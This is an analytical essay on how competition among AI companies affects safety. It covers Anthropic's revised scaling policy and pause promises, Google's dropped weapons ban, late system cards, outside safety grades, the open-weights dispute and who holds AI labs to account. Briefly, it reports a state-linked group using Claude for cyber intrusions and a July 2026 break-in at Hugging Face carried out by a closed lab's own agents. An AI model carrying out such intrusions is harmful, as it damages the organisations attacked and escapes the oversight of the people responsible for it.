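Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, that meant roughly a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation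 in which Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict the greatest pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic argues mainly that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

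In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and stronger models are available before such trials end. Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments to act, but American policy moved towards growth and competitiveness instead. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements, citing a report by the research organization RAND that calls the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

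In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

A company without rivals would have faced the same ambiguous tests and the same impossible security standard, but it could have waited. Anthropic thought these technical problems might one day require it to pause, but it was unwilling to promise that it would, mostly because of its rivals.

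Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Williams and Freund found that this exception had grown. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

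Critics answered that Anthropic had encouraged people to believe something stronger. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, an online forum, one said Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. He argued that a company has not committed to a pause if it can rewrite the rule whenever the rule would apply. Another said the change broke a "meaningful promise" on which people had based their careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A third critic pointed out that Dario Amodei stands to become very rich when Anthropic lists its shares. So does Karnofsky, through his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

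The old exception weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned an unconditional pledge. But the revision also changed the default when nobody knows how careful Anthropic's rivals are. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and needed a reason, such as a careless rival, to relax them. It now starts from weaker ones and must do more only if there is strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead. Labs reveal little about their unreleased models, so evidence of either kind will often be missing and the weaker safeguards will apply.

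Critics also objected to Karnofsky's claim that there was too little political will for slowing AI down. They thought Anthropic had helped keep that will low and should have been telling the public that competition was forcing it to give up important protections. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved towards that position, proposing mandatory tests in June and pacing in September. Williams and Freund were fairly positive about the revision overall, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised regular public risk reports, and was honest about a pledge they already doubted it would keep.

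Anthropic later softened the change. In an April 2026 revision, it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and under the July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company is to "strongly consider" doing so. This gives staff something to cite in an argument but doesn't oblige the company to pause. In July Anthropic also clarified what counts as highly capable. A model that made AI research dramatically faster would not qualify if other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. This narrows the cases in which the two promises to delay would apply.

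Anthropic had adjusted its rules under time pressure before. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that level. Anthropic said the dangers at this level depended little on theft by insiders. The timing suggests that the approaching launch played a part, though a launch can be urgent for many reasons other than competition.

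### Google's ban on weapons work

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". On 4 February 2025 it removed this promise, along with the rest of its list of forbidden uses. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead.

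They meant competition between countries, but Google also had commercial rivals for military work. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through the software company Palantir. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

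Google might have wanted Pentagon contracts even without rivals, as it did before the protests. But other labs gave it less reason to refuse, because the Pentagon could now buy similar models from them and Google's abstention would no longer have kept AI out of weapons. Rivalry was probably part of the cause, and citing competition with China made the decision easier to defend.

### Testing and release under pressure

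In July 2023, the leading American labs promised the White House that they would report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models, but they sometimes made models available without first reporting on them.

| Model | Release | System card or equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
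| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None at release | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |

The companies had explanations. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, though anyone could use it, and its first report on the model gave little detail about safety tests. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. xAI had not made the 2023 promise, but it had signed a later international one.

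A lab may finish its tests and be slow to write them up, so a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. GPT-4o is the clearest case of hurried testing. OpenAI launched it the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Washington Post later reported that the safety team had about a week to test it and that invitations to the launch party went out before the tests were done. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff.

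In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's new models had only days, compared with months for GPT-4's testers. OpenAI revised its risk framework shortly after those reports, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the revised framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Automated tests are faster, and a company that releases small updates often may need less time for each one. But part of expert testers' job is to find dangers that no automated test covers yet, and that takes time.

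OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is a clear example of a company changing its priorities in response to a rival. Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He postponed advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and its system card on 11 December. An OpenAI executive said the model had been in development for months. The projects known to have been postponed were commercial, so the episode isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped safety tests.

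### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers American and Chinese developers. The institute gathers public documents and sends the companies a survey, which some complete. Independent experts then give each company letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling superhuman AI, governance, and information sharing. The overall score is a grade average, with an A worth 4 and a C worth 2.

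| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 (D−) |

No company scored above a D in either edition for its plans to control superhuman AI, even though losing control of such systems is the danger AGI companies talk about most. The three highest-scoring companies also had the strongest models at the time. That could mean that leaders can be careful without falling behind, as the theory predicts, or just that they have larger safety teams and publish more.

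Small changes in the grades between editions mean little, because the institute changed some of the indicators and experts. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on superintelligence, and its graders rely heavily on what companies disclose, which counts against the Chinese firms. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates only how companies manage risk, had a similar top two in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, followed by Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. All of these grades predate Anthropic's third policy and the accidents of 2026, so they can't show how either affected safety.

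### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety, through a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which helps it recruit a researcher who has other offers. Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

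He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also refers to the practice only as "X" and doesn't name a company that changed because it lost a recruit. Outsiders therefore have to judge the claim by practices whose spread they can date.

Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic says both adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", which is accurate for OpenAI, but DeepMind took eight months. But governments were already involved. Britain had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published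 theirs that month. xAI released a draft, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August.

Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's example, and perhaps some competition for reputation, seem to have led the first two rivals to publish theirs. The cluster of publications in February 2025 looks much more like a response to a deadline that governments had arranged. California's law has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, which makes it harder for a company to withdraw its framework.

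The exceptions for careless rivals spread too. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its clause two months later. The labs may have taken the idea from METR, which had suggested wording for such exceptions. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's third policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

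Google researchers proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the practice did not start with Anthropic. Concern for reputation seems to have helped it spread. After xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the company, and xAI published one six weeks later. However, European rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in the meantime, and xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so the criticism may not have been the decisive reason.

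Another possible example is the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic activated stronger ones in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced comparable protections for its ChatGPT agent in July. No American law required either company to do this. But both had frameworks that called for such protection at about the same level of capability, and their models reached that level at around the same time, so OpenAI may have been following its own rules rather than Anthropic's example.

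In an unusual case of voluntary cooperation, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some of the outer safeguards removed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most tests. Both companies published somewhat embarrassing findings about themselves, which is hard to explain as pure marketing. Because the models were already on sale, the tests could not delay a launch.

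These practices spread for different reasons, but none forced a company to fall behind. Documents and filters cost some money and annoy some users. A lab that waits alone for better security could lose its lead, and on security Anthropic has retreated from its own earlier standard, which no rival has adopted. Anthropic also promises in writing to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safety measure if it can do so at a comparable or lower cost, but it "will not necessarily delay" a model to do so.

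Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Anthropic may have made those sacrifices, but that alone would not show that the strategy works. Showing that a race to the top can overcome commercial pressure would require a case in which a lab accepted a costly delay and its rivals then matched it because they were losing staff or customers. The delays of 2026 come closest, but they followed serious accidents and growing political attention, either of which could explain them.

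### Researchers who quit

If researchers prefer to work at careful labs, careless labs should lose staff to them. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and OpenAI's board set up a new safety committee that month. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so a rival with a better reputation for safety gained one of the field's best-known researchers, much as Amodei's account predicts.

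Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is harder to fit into that account. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

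Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports the researcher's claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives express more fear in private than to the press. He asked researchers at all the labs to demand different conditions, and suggested agreements between rivals on the pace of development or a temporary ban on some advances.

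Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, which noted that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down in an essay he had probably been working on before Coxon left.

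Coxon helped to build base models, so he is a better witness to how fast the companies wanted to go than to how well they tested their models. His account of private conversations is also impossible to check. Hubinger's agreement is stronger evidence, because a senior employee gains little by conceding such a charge against his own company. But it supports Coxon's claim about the danger more than his claim that rivalry causes it.

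Leike could leave OpenAI for a lab he considered more careful, but Coxon condemned both of the leading labs, including the one whose reputation for safety has done most to attract people like him. If other researchers come to agree with Coxon, a lab will find it harder to recruit them by being slightly more careful than its rivals.

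## Is superintelligence safer spread widely or held by a few?

Spreading powerful AI widely would probably make software safer in the long run, as long as defenders get the best models some months before attackers do. But it could be disastrous in the case of biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to make and deliver than software patches. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who argues hardest for giving everyone superintelligence, treats biology as a special case.

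### The dispute of July and August 2026

The AI companies argued about this publicly over the summer, mostly over open weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an episode that worried them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. In July Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, and some US officials reportedly wanted to restrict Chinese models.

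On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights. According to Fortune (2026), 25 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Huang became the letter's public face, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI and Google signed within days. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but Anthropic still had not signed.

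Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models make AI cheaper, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let many outsiders find and fix flaws. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to agree, since people who run open models need chips.

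Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to disagree. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called the harmless ones a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open-weights models would miss the main dangers, because terrorists are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses and the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that only the Chinese military sees. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

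Zuckerberg (2026) warned against an "extreme concentration of power" in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a newspaper article published the next day. He made the same case at much greater length in his essay of 10 August, which contains the phrase "balance of power" 23 times, by PPC Land's count.

### The case for spreading it

People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check as long as none of them is much stronger than the rest. Superintelligence would make whoever held it much stronger, so Zuckerberg concludes that everyone should have it. In his essay for Meta, he imagines a person who alone has a superintelligent lawyer and wins even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today. He also argues that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills,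 people would use them to secure their own systems. He considers it most dangerous for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

The June shutdown is better evidence for his position than anything in his essay. One government department cut off every customer of two leading models with a letter, and it could not have done that to people running a model on their own computers. Closed models also carry a risk that their makers tend to play down. If someone steals the weights, attackers will have a model that most defenders don't.

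Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, doubts that giving both sides superintelligence makes a contest fairer. If every litigant had a machine that could write endless motions, lawsuits would cost more, and the richer side might still win. The argument for spreading superintelligence widely also assumes that each person can block what others might do to them, which is reasonable for lawsuits but much less so for weapons.

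### The case for containing it

Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Some attacks may take fewer resources than any defense against them, in which case the number of people able to carry one out matters a great deal.

Suppose a million people have a model that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Giving everyone else the same model helps only if they can stop the attack or deter the attacker, and someone who expects to die or stay anonymous is hard to deter. If five companies hold the model instead, and each has a 2% chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate the disagreement. Amodei fears that one person among millions will use the model to cause a catastrophe,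 while Zuckerberg fears that one of the few institutions holding it will abuse it, perhaps slowly and within the law.

A mistake with open weights is also permanent. In his June essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. The government could reverse a closed model's release by ordering the company to switch the model off, but it has no way to switch off published weights, so a test before release is the only chance to catch the problem.

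The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which is often more secure because many people look for its flaws. The comparison fails when a flaw needs fixing, because someone who downloaded a model to plan an attack will keep the old version, whereas people who run insecure software want the fix to protect their own computers.

Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous. But a fair test would have to account for users' ability to remove the safeguards from weights they have downloaded, so an open model would fail more often than a closed one with the same abilities. Mandatory testing could therefore have much the same effect as a ban on the strongest open models, which would leave Anthropic with less competition.

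### Software: patches can spread

AI has become good at repairing software as well as attacking it. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. A year later GPT-6 Cyber found 81 real flaws in Firefox alone.

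Attackers have made progress too. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using Claude against about 30 organizations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and said that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude's closed weights did not prevent the attack, but they let Anthropic notice it and ban the accounts, which no one could have done if the group had been running a downloaded model. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the case for open models. The attackers were a closed lab's own agents, and Zuckerberg says Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities.

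Defenders have a great advantage in software because a patch takes almost no effort to copy. But as Daly notes, they have to protect everything all the time, while attackers choose when and where to strike. The outcome therefore depends largely on timing. Say defenders get a model L months before attackers have one as good, and need F months to find the flaws it can expose, fix them and install the fixes. If F is greater than L, attackers have F − L months to exploit those flaws.

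The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks suggests that L could be about five months. A browser maker that can fix and update its product in two months would be safe from these flaws. A water company that needs 18 months would be vulnerable for 13. (Attackers who get around a closed model's safeguards, as the group using Claude did, shorten L for everyone.)

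Publishing weights sooner reduces both L and F. L falls because attackers get the model earlier, and F falls for volunteer programmers, small hospitals and others whom no lab would think to put on a list of trusted users. Which effect is larger probably varies by type of system, and there is no good public measurement of either. Zuckerberg may be right that AI will eventually make most of the world's code provably secure, but water companies will have to withstand attacks until then.

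### Biology: defense is slow

Much less of a biological defense can simply be copied. Researchers can share a vaccine design in seconds, but somebody still has to test it, manufacture it and get a dose to each person. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid vaccines. Regulators authorized the first of those vaccines extraordinarily fast, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but vaccinating most of the world took far longer. If F is two years, a five-month head start still leaves 19 months of danger.

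It is less certain how much today's models would help an attacker. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) tested expert virologists and OpenAI's o3 on practical laboratory problems. The virologists got about 22% right in their own specialties, and o3 got about 44%. Making a weapon takes far more than answering such questions, and the large laboratory trial that Anthropic cited in February did not settle the matter. Amodei's claim that attackers have the advantage is plausible, but he supports it with a single historical case and no measurements.

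Zuckerberg concedes more on biological risks than on most other dangers. In July he wrote that "biological risks" might call for more coordination between governments and other institutions, while wide access was the better answer to most other dangers, including hacking, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AI CEOs*. In the August essay he says the subject needs "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear.

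The low number of past attacks is only partly reassuring, because expertise has been one of the main barriers and a capable model might supply it. Daly calls waiting for harmful examples "a terrible standard for events that are rare but catastrophic". For example, if open models raised the chance of a catastrophic attack to 1% a year, there would still be a 90% chance that the first ten years passed without one, and people would have been downloading the models all that time.

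Controls on materials make sense whichever side is right, but they would not be enough if the materials are as easy to get as Amodei says.

### Between open and closed

Both sides write as if the choice were between giving everyone superintelligence and locking it up. Most of the practical options fall somewhere between.

Everyone could have the same model but very different amounts of compute. Zuckerberg's plan for safety depends on unequal compute, because he expects police and armed forces to keep criminals in check by running more copies of the same models, and sometimes better ones. But his plan for freedom depends on individuals being strong enough to check those same institutions. He does not say how large an advantage would let institutions prevent crime without making tyranny possible. His auction for extra compute would not settle this, since the rich could outbid everyone else.

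Unequal access to compute also protects people better from some attacks than from others. A criminal with one computer can attack far fewer networks at a time than a gang with a data center. But a would-be bioterrorist may need only a few good answers from an AI, which one computer can provide.

A lab could also delay releasing a model's weights until defenders have had time to use the model. The delay stops helping once someone else publishes an equally good model. Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in 2026, so holding back American weights for a year would give defenders about four months. For the other eight, people could use a Chinese model instead. Four months would help defenders fix browsers but would do very little to help them stockpile vaccines.

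Staged access for trusted users already exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each offered their strongest hacking models to approved defenders first. Zuckerberg also accepts a version of this, since his plan for early government access includes "potentially some period of advantage" in using new models. Deciding who counts as trusted is difficult. A lab is likely to approve a large bank and overlook the two volunteers who maintain a program the bank relies on.

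Finally, a developer could publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. This did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated tests, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to put the knowledge back. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it, and a much more capable model might work it out from ordinary textbooks. Amodei mentions research with a similar aim by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

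Developers can test for this danger before they publish a model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It reported that they still fell short of its "High" capability level. This kind of test gives a better estimate of an open model's risk than one that leaves the safeguards in place.

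### What Meta releases

Meta has been more cautious in its releases than in its argument. Muse Spark, which it introduced in April 2026, has closed weights. On the day Zuckerberg's essay came out, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Chan and Ortutay report that Meta also announced a way that day for developers to build on the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta keeps closed.

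This is a sensible way to release models, and OpenAI does much the same, but it does not disperse power in the way the essay describes. Daly writes that "giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." Meta can't take Glimmer back from its users, but someone with Glimmer could not hold a company with Spark in check. Zuckerberg could answer that Meta has only just resumed open releases. Publishing the weights of Meta's best model would show that he is serious about dispersing power, but in Amodei's view it would also be the riskiest thing Meta could do.

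### Chinese open models and American policy

Washington cannot control how widely strong open models spread, because American companies are not the only ones making them. Anyone, including criminals, can download Kimi K3, so stopping an American lab from publishing an equally capable model would prevent very little harm. The decision to publish still matters at the frontier, because an American lab that released its best weights would give everyone, including China, abilities that no open model yet has.

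American businesses have already adopted Chinese AI models. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance. The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which cost billions of dollars to remove. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

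Such a ban would address American dependence on China and the risk that a model behaves in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. It would do nothing about terrorists, which Amodei also says of the broader ban. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and wants to make it easier for American labs to build better ones. The American startup Reflection AI, backed by about $800 million from Nvidia, released its first open model in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

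As of mid-October, the U.S. government had not banned American businesses from using Chinese open models or put the models' developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. It has acted mainly on chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November that requires overseas data centers serving Chinese companies to identify who uses their American chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December three more chip bills cleared the last obstacle to being added to the annual defense bill.

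| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems | In force |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Makes overseas data centers identify users; adds licenses for chip sales to five countries | In force |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Tighten limits on chips and chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the final defense bill, not yet law |
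| Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill | Bars the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, or models derived from them | Proposed; final bill not yet published |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |

The chip measures might slow the next Chinese open model, but they can't affect the ones already on people's computers. None of the measures in the table requires developers to check, before publishing an open model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that over the summer the administration was close to issuing a process for reviewing the most advanced models, but planned to make it voluntary.

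## Who can hold the few companies building AGI to account?

Government is the strongest outside check on the companies building AGI, because very few others can overrule their leaders. Founders control the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to put the public's interest ahead of investors', but the one at OpenAI lost its only open conflict with the chief executive, and the one at Anthropic has never had such a conflict in public. But governments can also abuse their power. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its opinions.

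### Why so few companies can compete

Most of the $725 billion that the largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026 was for data centers and their chips. Universities and governments have fallen far behind. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that companies owned 80% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, up from 40% in 2019. About three-quarters of the total computing power was in the United States. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, but incomplete coverage does not explain so large a shift.

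Even fewer companies supply the chips. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon provided much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

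A newcomer also faces rising costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a company that took three years to catch up would face a bill about 14 times as large as when it started. It can save a lot of money by following others' published methods, as DeepSeek has, but that only gets it close to the frontier.

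Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 flotation shows what staying at the frontier costs. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, a report on the German site finanzen.net, the company has promised to pay about $901 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It made an operating loss in the third quarter, mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which was much more expensive than buying under long-term contracts. A newcomer without such contracts would pay those higher prices for all its computing power.

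### Rivals that own and supply one another

Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both companies also develop their own models and rent computers to Anthropic. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a report that Anthropic must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, however much capacity it uses.

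Despite its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Anthropic promised in return to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. A few months later, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Much of the money that suppliers invest in the labs comes back to them as revenue.

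The oddest of these deals is with Elon Musk. In February 2026 he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". By May Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI built to catch up with its rivals. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by the end of 2029 and reportedly provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. From early 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore take a large amount of computing power away from a competitor, though SpaceX would lose one of its biggest customers.

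These ties give the suppliers a reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, though they don't give them formal control, since Anthropic's strategic partners mostly get shares without votes. A regulator that held back one of Anthropic's models for six months would also threaten the income of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have experience lobbying.

### Who can overrule the chief executive?

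The table compares the share of each company that its controlling group owns with the share of votes the group holds. The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from their 2025 proxy statements, and those for SpaceX come from a 2016 filing with the Federal Communications Commission.

| Company | Who has control | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% |
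| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Under 15% | A little over half |
| SpaceX (xAI) | A trust of Elon Musk's | 54% in 2016 | 78% in 2016 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 10% | At least 50.1% on general matters |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% in October 2025 | Appoints every director |

Zuckerberg can replace any director who displeases him, which weakens his promise that Meta's board will review whether each release meets its safety criteria. Musk's holding has changed since 2016, but SpaceX's flotation in June 2026 concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Hassabis, by contrast, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to a board that Page and Brin can elect by themselves.

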